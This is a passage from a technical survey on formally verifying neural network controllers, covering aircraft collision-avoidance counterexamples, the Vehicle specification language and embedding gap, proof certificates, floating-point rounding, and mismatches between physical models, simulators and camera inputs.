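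Part of the difficulty is that the table is designed to allow a small probability of collision in return for fewer alerts, while a reachability proof fails if a collision is possible at all. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* (2021) therefore gives probabilistic guarantees for VerticalCAS networks that depend on a stochastic model of the aircraft's motion.

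### Collisions in the ACAS Xu networks

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, tried to prove the full ACAS Xu prototype safe at all speeds in its operating range. They assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every command exactly, and an intruder that flies straight. These assumptions favor the system, so a failure under them could not be explained by sensor error, imperfect compliance, or intruder maneuvers.

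Their method rounds the state to a grid before it reaches the network. The network then sees only finitely many inputs, so it behaves like a lookup table, and one can simply run it on the relevant inputs instead of reasoning about its neurons. The search starts from the near collisions and goes backward:

1. Take a small set of states in which the aircraft are too close, and assume some last command.
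2. Compute exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier. For a fixed turn rate, this is a linear calculation in positions and velocities.
3. Keep only the earlier states in which the network would have given that command.
4. Repeat until no states remain, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 ft apart, where the system isn't yet active.

In the second case, a path leads from a legitimate start to a near collision. Bak and Tran then replay that start on the original networks, without rounding. If no near collision occurs, they refine the grid and search again.

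The first attempt had 1,267,200 sets of unsafe states to check, and it usually found a real collision in under a minute. In one encounter, the network commands a turn as soon as the intruder comes into range, but the ownship is too slow to get clear. Katz and colleagues' property requires this turn in a head-on encounter, but the turn doesn't prevent the collision. In another encounter, the ownship is already moving away from the intruder's path, and the network turns it back into it.

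Bak and Tran also proved the system safe when the ownship flies at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s, but only for the version that rounds its inputs. The proof took 32 minutes. At 964 ft/s, the original networks again allowed a near collision. The proof also checks separation only once per second, so two aircraft closing at more than 1,000 ft/s can cross the whole danger zone between checks. The counterexamples are still valid because their near collisions occur at the times checked.

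Random simulation missed near collisions that the backward search found. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million random encounters each. When the aircraft were at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 near collisions on average. None in any batch involved an ownship faster than 452 ft/s, whereas the backward search found one at 882 ft/s. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, most batches contained no near collisions.

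### VerSAILLE's analysis of the vertical networks

Genin and colleagues also studied neural controllers for collision-free flight in 2021, before VerSAILLE. According to Teuber and colleagues, Genin's group used simplified networks that output a single acceleration, approximated the safe regions with boxes, and acknowledged that their technique was incomplete. Genin's group published neither the networks nor the running times, so Teuber and colleagues tried the technique on their own faulty cruise controller, where it had not finished after 50 hours.

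For VerSAILLE, Teuber and colleagues used the envelope and the invariant from Jeannin's first theorem to check the larger VerticalCAS networks, which have 270 ReLUs each. The query covered intruders in level flight up to 8,000 ft above or below, ownship climb or descent rates up to 100 ft/s, and times from 6 to 40 seconds before the conflict. (Below 6 seconds, VerticalCAS reuses its advisory for 6 seconds.) In the table, "strong" marks advisories that require the higher acceleration.

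| Previous advisory | Result | Total time (h) | Counterexample regions | First one found after (h) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | 0.35 | – | – |
| Do not descend | safe | 0.28 | – | – |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.45 | 49,428 | 0.04 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | unsafe | 5.18 | 34,658 | 0.08 |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min, strong | unsafe | 4.05 | 5,360 | 0.97 |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min, strong | unsafe | 4.89 | 11,323 | 0.36 |
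| Descend at 2,500 ft/min, strong | unsafe | 3.66 | 5,259 | 1.39 |
| Climb at 2,500 ft/min, strong | unsafe | 4.45 | 7,846 | 0.53 |

In one of the collisions, the network first issues an advisory for the pilot to climb at 1,500 ft/min or more, then reverses it to a strong descent at 1,500 ft/min. Six seconds after the reversal, the aircraft are in an avoidable near mid-air collision.

A rough calculation shows why a reversal is dangerous. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 25 ft/s when the advisory reverses, and the pilot responds with the minimum acceleration for a strong advisory, about 10.7 ft/s². The aircraft takes 4.7 seconds to go from climbing to descending at the same rate, and by then it is back at its original altitude. After six seconds it is only 33 ft below that altitude, whereas it would have been 150 ft above it had it kept climbing. If an intruder is flying level at the original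 altitude, the reversal turns a safe encounter into a near collision.

The number of regions doesn't measure how often encounters would end this way. A network with more affine pieces can break the same unsafe area into more regions. The envelope from the first theorem also requires each advisory to be safe on its own, so some regions may contain only advisories that a later advisory would correct.

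The two positive results have limits as well. Like Jeannin and colleagues, Teuber and colleagues left out "clear of conflict" advisories, for which the 2019 study found most of its counterexamples. "Safe" here therefore means that the network's active advisories are safe, not that the network always alerts in time. For intruders that climb or descend, a partial search found near collisions even after "do not climb" and "do not descend". In these cases the advised rates are interpreted as relative to the intruder, and the outcome might differ with absolute rates.

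### Agreements, corrections and the role of the envelope

Julian and Kochenderfer proved their vertical networks safe, while Teuber and colleagues found six of eight unsafe. These results are compatible because the networks differ in size and training, and the two methods check different sets of states. Julian and Kochenderfer's closed-loop proof covers only states that arise when the network has controlled the aircraft since alerts began, while Teuber and colleagues' method, VerSAILLE, covers the whole invariant. The closed-loop proof is enough if every encounter begins as the model assumes, but the wider check is needed if an air traffic controller or a sudden maneuver by the intruder can put the aircraft into other states. Running both methods on the same networks would show how much of the difference in results comes from the choice of states.

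The methods agree most on the problems caused by reversals. The proof with a delayed pilot failed because of reversals, and a reversal caused the collision six seconds after the changed advisory. In one of Bak and Tran's ACAS Xu encounters, the command also switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the near collision. The angle to the intruder wraps around from $-180$ to 180 degrees at that moment, so the network's input jumps although the aircraft have barely moved. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

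In several cases, one analysis corrected another. The envelope revealed bad advice in a table that its designers had optimized, and the backward search found collisions in networks that had passed most of their sanity checks. Mosaic's exact check, by contrast, proved the "do not climb" network safe when the 2019 method of straight segments would not have been enough. It was the only network that needed the exact check to pass.

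VerSAILLE's vertical results depended on Jeannin's envelope, and the two successful proofs that used it took 21 and 17 minutes. But the envelope covers only climbing and descending, so it can't be used to check the turns of ACAS Xu or HorizontalCAS. For those, Bak and Tran needed only the equations of motion and the networks. New certification methods, including the one in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), still use both kinds of networks as test cases.

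The choice of envelope also affects the six negative verdicts. Jeannin and colleagues' longer paper already includes proved conditions that account for later advisories. Repeating VerSAILLE's analysis with these conditions would distinguish the advisories that make a collision unavoidable from those the network still has time to correct.

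## Do the two proofs add up to one proof of the running program?

Even if a verifier can check every condition, a correct system proof and a correct network proof may not amount to a proof about the running program. In VerSAILLE, KeYmaera X proves the envelope safe, Mosaic proves that the network stays inside it, and an argument on paper joins the results. No program checks that both tools received the same condition. Both tools also treat numbers as exact reals, while a network in a car computes with rounded ones.

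### Two correct proofs and a car off the road

In the small example of the car in the crosswind, the safety proof requires that $|N(x_0, x_1) + 2x_0 - x_1| < 1.25$ whenever both sensor readings are within 3.25 m of the middle of the road. In the proof, the wind shift contributes at most 1 m to the car's distance from the middle at each step, sensor errors at most 0.75 m and the network's term less than 1.25 m, so the car stays less than 3 m from the middle.

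Neural networks learn best when their inputs are all of a similar, small size. Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues (2025) therefore scale each reading in *Vehicle* before it enters the car's network. A reading of $x$ meters becomes $z = (x + 4)/8$, so readings from $-4$ to 4 become numbers from 0 to 1.

Suppose a developer copies the requirement from the system proof into the verifier and forgets the scaling. The verifier then checks $|N(z_0, z_1) + 2z_0 - z_1| < 1.25$ for inputs between $-3.25$ and 3.25. The network $N(z_0, z_1) = z_1 - 2z_0$ passes easily, because the sum is always zero. In the car, however, the same network receives scaled readings, and its output is

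$$\frac{x_1 + 4}{8} - 2 \cdot \frac{x_0 + 4}{8} = \frac{x_1 - 2x_0 - 4}{8}$$

If the car starts at rest in the middle of the road, in still air and with perfect sensors, this output is $-0.5$, so the car drifts to one side. Its position over the first five steps is 0, $-0.5$, $-1.4$, $-2.5$ and $-3.6$ m, which takes it past the edge of the road at $-3$ m. The system proof and the verifier's answer are both correct, but they are about different functions.

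### The embedding gap

Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues describe the general situation with an embedding function $e$, which turns physical quantities into the network's inputs, and an unembedding function $u$, which turns its outputs back into physical quantities. The controller in the system is then $u \circ f \circ e$, where $f$ is the trained network. With the encoding included, the decomposition into a system proof and a network proof has three parts:

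$$\forall h.\ \Phi(h) \Rightarrow \Psi(s(h))$$
$$\forall g.\ \Xi(g) \Rightarrow \Phi(u \circ g \circ e)$$
$$\Xi(f)$$

$\Psi$ is the safety of the whole system $s$, $\Phi$ is the condition on the controller in physical units, and $\Xi$ is the condition on the network's raw inputs and outputs. A theorem prover can handle the top line, and a network verifier can handle the bottom one. There was no practical method for the middle line, a problem that Daggitt, Kokke and colleagues call the embedding gap.

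For the car, one can do the middle step by hand. Substituting $x = 8z - 4$ turns the range of readings into $0.09375 \le z \le 0.90625$ and the requirement into

$$2.75 < N(z_0, z_1) + 16z_0 - 8z_1 < 5.25$$

This formula has only two inputs, yet no reader could tell that it describes a road. When a network takes an image, the condition can involve tens of thousands of inputs, which makes it impractical to write out in a theorem prover. Network verifiers can't do the step either, because they aren't built to handle arbitrary encoding programs or quantities that aren't continuous.

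*Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* gives the example of a yes/no input, which might be encoded as 0 for "no" and 1 for "yes". A query can say that the input is 0 or 1, but each such "or" makes verification much slower, so people usually allow the whole interval from 0 to 1. The verifier may then report a violation at 0.5, which is neither "yes" nor "no". Widening the range is sound, but it can make a safe network fail verification.

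People usually write the condition three times, once each for the training software, the verifier and the theorem prover, and judge informally that the versions agree. But *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* mentions published cases in which the training objective and the verified property differed, even for simple robustness properties.

### One specification for all the tools

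Vehicle is a language and compiler that lets the developer write the condition once. The specification for the car declares a network with two inputs and one output, defines the scaling, and states the requirement in meters, so an engineer who knows nothing about machine learning can read and check it. The compiler translates the specification for three kinds of tools.

For training, Vehicle turns the condition into a loss function that measures how badly the network violates it. Gradient descent can reduce this loss along with the ordinary training error. A low loss doesn't guarantee that the condition holds everywhere, so the network still needs verification.

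For verification, Vehicle does the substitution above automatically. It eliminates the physical variables by solving for them in terms of the network's inputs and outputs, then produces queries for the verifier Marabou. The car needs two queries because a violation can lie above 5.25 or below 2.75. If Marabou finds a violation, Vehicle translates it back into two sensor readings in meters for the developer.

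For the system proof, Vehicle exports the condition to a theorem prover. The export includes the scaling, so the proof is about the controller as the car uses it. The 2025 version supported only Agda. In their 2026 paper, Daggitt and colleagues added Rocq, Isabelle/HOL and Imandra, and used each of the four provers to prove the car safe for journeys of any length. Exporting to each prover took fewer than 1,000 lines of compiler code, compared with about 64,000 for the connections to training software and verifiers.

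The provers differ in their support for real numbers. Agda's standard library has none, so Vehicle exports fractions, which is sound only if the network contains no functions such as tanh. Rocq has large libraries for real analysis, and Daggitt and colleagues used them for a system with continuous motion.

A prover also has to detect when someone retrains the network. Agda users check their proofs several times a minute, so running Marabou each time would be too slow. Vehicle instead stores Marabou's verdict with a hash, a short fingerprint of the network file. If the file changes, the hash no longer matches and the proof fails. The exports to Agda and Rocq support this check, but those to Isabelle and Imandra don't yet, so their users have to track changes to the network themselves.

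Vehicle doesn't make any new conditions verifiable. Marabou accepts only linear constraints, and Vehicle reports an error if a specification contains others. It therefore can't yet handle the cruise controller's monitor, which contains squares and products. Daggitt and colleagues write that existing solvers for nonlinear conditions would first have to support VNN-LIB 2.0. Until then, the link between Mosaic and KeYmaera X remains on paper, although Samuel Teuber, who developed VerSAILLE with Mitsch and Platzer, also worked on the 2026 version of Vehicle.

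### What the provers take on trust

An interactive theorem prover normally accepts a statement only if its small core has checked every step of the proof, but the network's condition is an exception. In Rocq, the condition is an axiom, a statement accepted without proof, about a function whose definition the prover does not have. Agda and Imandra treat it similarly. Isabelle makes it an assumption of a locale, a named context, so theorems proved there hold only for functions that satisfy the assumption. The advantage is that someone could later prove the assumption for a particular network, and all the theorems would then apply to that network without further assumptions.

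The safety theorem therefore shows that the car stays on the road if the verifier is right and Vehicle translated the condition correctly. The core checks everything except these two assumptions.

The translation has been proved sound only in part. Daggitt and colleagues gave the Vehicle language a formal semantics in 2025 and proved in Agda that compiling it to loss functions and to queries is sound. These proofs didn't cover the export to theorem provers. The 2026 paper adds a soundness theorem for the step that prepares the export, but its short proof assumes that the type checker and two other parts of the compiler are correct. Daggitt and colleagues acknowledge that Vehicle and the prover could give the same specification different meanings, but argue that the risk is low because the language is small.

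The Rocq file for the car, as printed in the 2026 paper, appears to scale readings differently from the Agda file. The Agda file adds 4 to each reading and divides the sum by 8. The Rocq file has no brackets around the sum, so under the usual rules of precedence it adds $4/8$ to the reading. A reading of 3.25 m then becomes 3.75 instead of 0.906. Rocq would still accept a safety proof that uses this file, because the file states the condition as an axiom, but the axiom would describe a different controller from the one that Marabou checked. The brackets may be missing only from the printed listing. Rocq can't detect this kind of error, so a person has to find it by comparing the files.

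Daggitt and colleagues argue that putting the network itself into the prover, which would avoid the translation, is impractical. The popular machine-learning library PyTorch has about 3,500 operators, while earlier attempts to represent trained networks in provers supported only three and still became slow. According to the 2025 paper, the largest networks verified entirely inside an interactive theorem prover had a few hundred neurons.

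### A drug pump in Rocq

The car's proof uses only addition and a few absolute values, because the car is modelled in discrete steps. To test the method on continuous dynamics, Daggitt and colleagues verified a device that gives patients the antibiotic vancomycin. Its network receives the current drug concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and chooses the next dose. The concentration must never exceed a safe limit.

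The proof uses a one-compartment model, which treats the body as a single volume of blood $V_d$. If $k_a$ is the rate at which the blood absorbs the drug and $k_e$ the rate at which the body eliminates it, a dose $D$ produces after time $t$ the concentration

$$C(D, t) = \frac{D\,k_a}{V_d\,(k_a - k_e)}\left(e^{-k_e t} - e^{-k_a t}\right)$$

The concentration rises to a peak at time $t^* = \ln(k_a/k_e)/(k_a - k_e)$ and then falls. Daggitt and colleagues require the time between doses to be at least $t^*$, so that every earlier dose is already past its peak when the next one arrives. From then on the earlier doses contribute less and less, and the new one contributes at most its peak. The total therefore stays below the limit if the network satisfies

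$$C_{\text{now}} + C(N(x), t^*) \le C_{\text{safe}}$$

Induction on the number of doses extends this to a treatment of any length. The Rocq proof is about 1,200 lines long, and much of it concerns derivatives and the location of the peak. Daggitt and colleagues believe it is the first proof in a general-purpose theorem prover that a continuous system with a neural controller is safe for all time.

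The two tools had to use the same number, which neither could represent exactly. With the parameters in the generated file, $k_a = 4.5$, $k_e = 3.5$, $V_d = 10$ and a limit of 30, the peak comes after $\ln(9/7) \approx 0.25$ time units. Marabou can't process logarithms or exponentials, so the specification gives it decimal bounds, for example that $e^{-k_e t^*}$ lies between 0.4149 and 0.4150. A Rocq library for interval arithmetic proves that these bounds are correct. With them, the peak from a dose is at most 0.041535 times the dose, so the condition on the network becomes linear. At a current concentration of 20, this allows a dose of up to 240.8, while the exact limit is 241.0. Using sound bounds therefore lowers the maximum dose by about a tenth of a percent.

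The system proof holds for any positive $k_a$, $k_e$ and $V_d$ with $k_a \ne k_e$. Covering a patient with a different metabolism therefore requires new decimal bounds and another run of the verifier, but not a new induction.

Daggitt and colleagues trained a network with hidden layers of 128 and 64 neurons on the specification, and Marabou verified it. They did this to show that some network can satisfy the specification. This also matters for the logic, because an axiom that no function could satisfy would make every statement provable in Rocq. The verification doesn't show that the device treats patients well, since a network that always gave a dose of zero would also satisfy the safety condition.

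The tools also differ in how they handle strict inequalities. According to a footnote, Marabou's limitations forced Daggitt and colleagues to adapt the specification. In the Rocq file they print, the safety condition covers concentrations only up to 29.7. Between 29.7 and 30, the file instead requires the dose to be below 0.001. It also requires every dose to be greater than zero. At a concentration of exactly 30, such a dose pushes the peak over the limit by at most 0.00004. This excess is medically negligible, but the induction assumes that the peak never exceeds 30, and the printed conditions don't imply this. Daggitt and colleagues correctly say that the original conditions are enough for the theorem, but Marabou checked the adapted ones. Software that rounds doses below 0.001 down to zero would close the gap if the specification included that step in the unembedding function.

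### Verdicts that come with a proof

The prover relies on two things it does not check, the translation and the verifier. The verifier is a large program that its developers have optimized for speed. Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) point out in *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* that the algorithms are sound in theory but their implementations sometimes contain bugs.

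If a verifier reports a violation, anyone can check it by running the network on the reported input. A verdict of "unsatisfiable", meaning that no violation exists, gives no input to run, so the verifier has to supply a proof certificate, a record of its reasoning that a much simpler program can check. For ReLU networks, the record is a tree of case splits with a short calculation at the end of each branch.

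The two-neuron network from the background section shows what this arithmetic looks like. The question was whether $y = -\text{ReLU}(2x_1) + \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ can reach 0.5. If both neurons are active, then $y = -x_1 - x_2$, with $x_1 \ge 0$ and $x_2 \ge 0$. Adding these two inequalities to $y \ge 0.5$ gives

$$x_1 + x_2 + y \ge 0.5$$

The left side is zero, so this case is impossible. The certificate for this branch contains only the multipliers for the three inequalities, which are all 1. In the branch where the second neuron is inactive, $y = -2x_1$, and the certificate multiplies $y \ge 0.5$ by 1 and $x_1 \ge 0$ by 2. The checker adds the inequalities and confirms that the branches cover all cases. The check doesn't depend on how the verifier found the splits or the multipliers.

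Marabou can produce such certificates for networks with piecewise linear activation functions. According to Elboher and colleagues, the certificates take up a lot of memory because their size grows with the number of splits, and the verifier has to switch off optimizations that it can't record. The aircraft proofs by Katz and colleagues needed about 37,000 splits per network, so a certificate for one of them would have tens of thousands of branches.

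The checker has to be trustworthy too. Marabou's built-in checker is a C++ program that computes with rounded numbers. Another group wrote a checker in Imandra and proved it sound. It uses exact arithmetic, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* reports that this makes it slow.

Elboher and colleagues propose to shorten the certificates by verifying a smaller network instead. Their method removes neurons with similar output ranges and replaces their combined effect on the next layer with an interval. Suppose two neurons always output between 0 and 0.1, and the next layer multiplies one by 1 and the other by $-2$. Their combined contribution is between $-0.2$ and 0.1, so the smaller network adds that interval in their place. The full certificate combines a proof that the smaller network is safe with a proof that its possible outputs always include the original's.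 To save time, the method first verifies without certificates and produces them only after finding the network safe. If the intervals are too wide, it restores some neurons and tries again. Elboher and colleagues call this work in progress and leave the implementation and evaluation for later.

Daggitt and colleagues expect that Vehicle could import certificates. In Isabelle, an imported proof could discharge the locale's assumption for a specific network, so Isabelle's core would check the whole argument. Isabelle would then have to contain the network's weights. The drug pump's network would be a reasonable first test because it has 192 hidden neurons and about 9,000 parameters, roughly the size that provers have handled.

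### Reasoning about the software and the plant in one logic

Certificates make the verdict on the network reliable, but a controller also contains ordinary software. KeYmaera X can't analyze software written in Java, and Java verifiers can't handle differential equations, so engineers usually rewrite the software as a hybrid program. The safety proof then also depends on that translation being correct.

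*Heterogeneous Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Ulbrich and colleagues, 2026) combines the logics themselves. dL belongs to a family of dynamic logics, some of which cover programming languages such as Java. The framework combines two such logics into one whose programs can contain parts in both languages, for example a loop that alternates between Java code and a differential equation. Anything proved in one of the original logics remains valid in the combination. Teuber and colleagues proved the rules sound in Isabelle. They also showed that, under common assumptions, the combined logic is relatively complete if both original logics are.

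The example is a car that must stop before a stop sign. A Java method chooses the acceleration and works only with integers, while the plant uses real numbers. The combined formula must therefore relate the two. It sets the integer distance equal to the real distance times 100, rounded to the nearest integer, and the integer speed is rounded in the same way.

This makes rounding part of the safety proof. If the model's distances are in meters, a car 12.496 m from the sign has an integer distance of 1,250 instead of 1,249.6. A controller that used this number without correction could brake too late. The Java code's braking test therefore subtracts 1 from the distance and adds 1 to the speed, which more than covers a rounding error of half a unit. Taking overflow into account, the Java verifier KeY proves that the code brakes whenever this test requires it. KeYmaera X proves that braking in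 those states is early enough. In the combined logic, these two results imply that the car never passes the sign.

Such a logic could turn a step like VerSAILLE's pen-and-paper argument into a formal proof. However, Teuber and colleagues have not yet included a neural network or turned their Isabelle formalization into a practical tool. Adding a network would require a logic for programs that evaluate networks, preferably with the arithmetic that the deployed code uses.

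### Rounding and the order of addition

That arithmetic is different from the verifier's. Computers usually store a network's numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and rounds the rest away. The result of a sum can then depend on the order of the additions. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example

$$2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$$

Double precision cannot represent $2^{53} + 1$ exactly. Suppose a program computes $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$. If the computer adds first and rounds down, the sum is $2^{53}$ and the result is 0. If it subtracts first, the result is 1. A verifier that uses real arithmetic gets 1 in either order.

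A neuron adds up many products, so the same thing can happen inside a network. ONNX, the file format developers use to pass networks to verifiers, doesn't specify the order of the additions. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* lists further reasons the same file can behave differently on different machines. Graphics cards add in parallel, in an order that can vary between runs. Machine-learning software may choose among several algorithms for the same operation, or merge two layers into one to save time. Mathematical libraries also differ in how they round functions such as the exponential.

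A verifier that computes with rounded numbers may wrongly conclude that no violation exists, even for the ideal network. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes efficient ways to find inputs that prove two verifiers unsound. A verifier may also be right about the ideal network while the deployed one behaves differently. *No Soundness in the Real World* argues that verifiers described as sound have the wrong target, because they give bounds only for the ideal network. Conversely, some violations that verifiers reported on competition benchmarks don't occur when the network runs in floating point.

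In single precision, rounding changes the result of each operation by at most about 6 parts in 100 million. If a neuron adds 64 products whose sizes total 10, the rounding error is at most about 0.00004, whatever the order of the additions. Later layers can amplify the error, but in a small controller network with moderate weights it stays tiny compared with the 1.25 in the car's requirement.

Even so, the car's proof has no room for it, because the budget of $1 + 0.75 + 1.25$ uses up the full 3 m. If the deployed network's output can differ from the ideal one by up to $\delta$, the car can be up to $3 + \delta$ from the middle and the next reading can be $3.25 + \delta$. The verifier never checked the network for readings beyond 3.25, so the induction fails. To fix this, the verifier must prove a slightly stronger condition, with $1.25 - \delta$ on the right. For example, if $\delta$ is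 at most 0.001, a bound of 1.249 is enough. Someone must then prove that $\delta$ is that small for every input, on the car's own hardware and software.

A margin isn't always available. On the boundary of the cruise controller's invariant, full braking at 100 is the only permitted action, and a rounded output of 99.99999 violates the monitor. Mosaic's ability to decide such cases exactly is therefore less useful for a deployed network than for an ideal one. Clipping the output to the brakes' range in the last layer can help, because a clipped value of 100 is exact. Otherwise the engineer needs an envelope with slack, such as one that assumes slightly weaker brakes.

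Whether the weights are moderate also depends on where the network comes from. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes work by Zombori and colleagues, who built networks with a hidden backdoor that a verifier can't detect if it ignores rounding. A neuron that adds and subtracts huge numbers, as in the example above, can have one value in the verifier's calculation and another in the car. A company that trains its own controller can look for such weights, and the bound on $\delta$ would reveal them because it would be enormous. The company has more reason to worry if it buys the network together with a certificate of safety.

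General-purpose software verifiers can in principle avoid the problem by verifying the code that actually runs, but they scale poorly to the size and complexity of neural network code. Another option is to convert the network's weights and signals to integers, because integer addition gives the same result in any order as long as nothing overflows. Specialized verifiers exist for such networks. A run-time monitor is less affected by the problem than either approach, because it checks the number the network has just produced, however the computer calculated it. The monitor's own formula must still allow for rounding, as VeriPhy's generated code does.

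### The weakest link

The system proof is the strongest part of the chain because a small core checks every step. The translation between tools is weaker. Vehicle has replaced three handwritten versions of a condition with one, but the two discrepancies in the printed Rocq files suggest that errors can still arise between tools. Such errors are easy to look for because the files are short and readable. The provers take the verifier's verdict as an explicit assumption, which certificates offer a way to remove for small networks.

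The step from the verified network to the running code has the least support. The specification language assumes real numbers, and Daggitt and colleagues call the treatment of finite precision an open problem. An axiom in the Rocq file makes the drug pump proof's dependence on Marabou explicit, but the file doesn't state that the pump's processor computes the same function as the one in the axiom. For a small controller with moderate weights, it would probably take only modest work to bound $\delta$ and add a matching margin. Neither the wind proof nor the drug-dosing proof includes this step, so both are proofs about an ideal controller.

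## Do the physical model and the sensor readings match the world?

Even if every proof is correct and the deployed code computes exactly the function the verifier checked, the car can still crash if its brakes deliver less than $B$, or if the radar reports a gap of 6 m when the real gap is 5 m. A safety theorem applies to a model of the plant and the readings the controller receives in that model. Only measurement can show whether a real car fits the model.

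Engineers who proved classical controllers safe also had to match their models to the world. They measured the brakes, added a safety margin and relied on well-understood physics. The same approach is enough for a network that receives a few measured numbers, but a network that receives images also needs a description of what the camera can show in every state. Some researchers consider this ordinary modeling work, while others consider it a gap that makes any proof relying on it worth little.

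### Two cars on a straight road

The physical model can be hard to match to the world even when the system has no camera. For 2025, the formal methods conference ABZ published a case study about a car with a neural controller on a highway and supplied a written specification and a simulator, highway-env. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, the paper by Prebet, Teuber and Platzer discussed earlier for its run-time guards, addresses this case study.

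Their dL model has two cars of length $L$ in one lane. The other car may choose any acceleration within its limits at any moment. The controlled car is guaranteed only to react at least once every $T$ seconds. It also can't count on its full braking power. The front car may brake as hard as $B_{\max}$, but the controlled car is sure only of the weaker $B_{\min}$. If the controlled car is behind, at position $x_e$ with speed $v_e$, and the other car is at $x_o$ with speed $v_o$, a crash is avoidable when

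$$x_e + \frac{v_e^2}{2B_{\min}} + L \ <\ x_o + \frac{v_o^2}{2B_{\max}}$$

The condition compares where the cars would stop if both braked now, with the rear car braking weakly at $B_{\min}$ and the front car braking hard at $B_{\max}$. Suppose both drive at 30 m/s, with $B_{\min} = 3$ and $B_{\max} = 5$ m/s². The rear car needs 150 m to stop and the front car 90 m, so the rear car must stay more than 60 m plus a car length behind. If both cars could be relied on to brake at 5 m/s², the rear car would only need to stay more than a car length behind.

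Prebet and colleagues proved in KeYmaera X that the cars never collide on a trip of any length, for all permitted values of the constants. They also proved the case in which the controlled car is in front and must avoid being hit from behind. To an observer moving at the speed limit, both cars drift backward and accelerating to the limit looks like braking to a stop, so this proof can reuse the idea from the first with the cars' roles changed. The two main proofs ran in 14.7 and 16.4 seconds.

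The network outputs "brake", "idle" or "accelerate" rather than an acceleration value, so Prebet and colleagues also proved that a controller of this kind refines the original envelope, and derived the monitor from it. They applied the monitor only to the case where the controlled car is behind.

### Where the simulator departed from the specification

In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car, but in the simulator's supplied configuration it lowers a target speed by one step of 5, and a simple controller then adjusts the car's speed toward that target. If the car is driving at 10 with a target of 20, "brake" lowers the target to 15 and the car speeds up. The monitor always permits "brake", so it would give no protection with this configuration. Prebet and colleagues switched the simulator to direct accelerations and trained a new network.

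The other cars also drove less aggressively than the specification allows. The simulator moves them with the Intelligent Driver Model, which was designed for studying traffic congestion and rarely makes a front car brake hard. Throughout training, the controlled car had its maximum braking power, so nothing pushed the network to keep the extra distance that weaker brakes require. Prebet and colleagues also suspect that the simulator draws its starting states from a small part of the permitted range.

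These differences explain why the network passed 1,000 simulated drives but failed verification. Simulations that started from the verifier's counterexamples produced 3,593 crashes when the front car made an emergency stop and 538 in normal traffic.

Prebet and colleagues changed the training for a second network, but it could still crash. They started 80% of training drives in states where a crash was avoidable, and in each control cycle gave the other cars a 15% chance of beginning an emergency stop. They also shrank the network to two layers of 16 neurons and assumed $B_{\min} = B_{\max} = 5$. The new network had no crashes in 1,000 drives behind a braking car, whereas the first had crashed in 99.6% of them. But the verifier still returned 11,059 counterexample regions after 1.9 hours, and simulations from those regions led to 4,852 crashes in normal traffic and 8,713 behind a braking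 car. These totals are not crash rates, since the simulations started only in counterexample regions. They also can't be compared with the first network's totals, because this query covered up to five cars instead of two.

Some of the new crashes seemed to contradict the proof. In 181 cases in normal traffic and 40 behind a braking car, the car crashed even if it braked fully from the start. These crashes occurred because the simulator uses Euler's method, which approximates the cars' continuous motion in small time steps.

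A short calculation shows how this can create a crash. If a simulator moves a car during each step of length $h$ at the speed it had when the step began, a car braking at $b$ from speed $v$ stops after

$$\frac{v^2}{2b} + \frac{vh}{2}$$

At ten steps per second, the extra term is an error of 1.5 m for a car at 30 m/s and 1 m for a car at 20 m/s, so the gap between them shrinks by half a meter too much. In the simulator, a car that really has 30 cm to spare would hit the one in front. At 100 steps per second, the excess is 5 cm. Prebet and colleagues found that shorter time steps removed the braking car's crashes, but almost all of the network's crashes remained.

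In one case study of traffic on a straight road, the formal model and the simulator, highway-env, disagreed about what the brake pedal does. The researchers assumed throughout that the specification was correct, though they concede that this won't always be justified, and concluded that highway-env in its present form is not a reliable basis for training safe controllers. Either the model or the simulator may be wrong when they disagree, and the study had no real car to check them against, but it does show how easily the two can differ.

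### Gusts that random wind rarely produces

Tests in random wind can also miss a controller's failures. In the VerSAILLE experiments, an airship controller trained for 1.4 million steps to avoid obstacles, with each gust drawn uniformly at random. It then flew 30,000 evaluation steps without a crash, and its developers expected verification to find it safe or almost safe. Verification instead found large unsafe regions, where the controller fails only after sequences of gusts that random wind almost never produces.

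Suppose a crash requires ten gusts in a row from the worst tenth of the range. If the gusts are independent, such a run begins at any given step with probability $0.1^{10}$, or one in ten billion, so 30,000 steps would almost certainly not include one. But real gusts often resemble the ones just before them. If a bad gust is followed by another bad one 80% of the time, the probability rises to $0.1 \times 0.8^9$, or about one in 75.

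This difference does not affect the proof, because the proof covers any gust up to a stated strength. It assumes less about the wind than the simulation did, though the limit on strength must still be correct. This is a good reason to prefer loose models, since an engineer can use weather records to defend a maximum wind speed far more easily than a complete probability distribution over gusts.

### No formula for what a camera shows

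For a network with measured inputs, the verifier's query $J \wedge \neg M$ mentions the gap, the closing speed and the acceleration. Now let the network $N$ receive a camera image. Write $h(s, \xi)$ for the image taken in state $s$ under conditions $\xi$, such as the lighting, the weather and the color of the car in front. The network is safe if

$$\forall s, \xi.\quad J(s) \ \to\ M\big(s,\ N(h(s, \xi))\big)$$

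A known formula was enough to bridge the embedding gap between meters and scaled inputs, but nobody can write down $h$. Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* that no interpretable equation leads from a physical state to the pixels of an image.

Leaving $h$ out and allowing any image in any state doesn't work. The query would include a car 5 m from a collision whose camera shows an empty road. A network could pass only by choosing, for every image, an action that is safe in all states. For the cruise controller, that means always braking fully. Checking small pixel changes around a set of photographs isn't enough either, because most images the camera will take are not close to any of those photographs.

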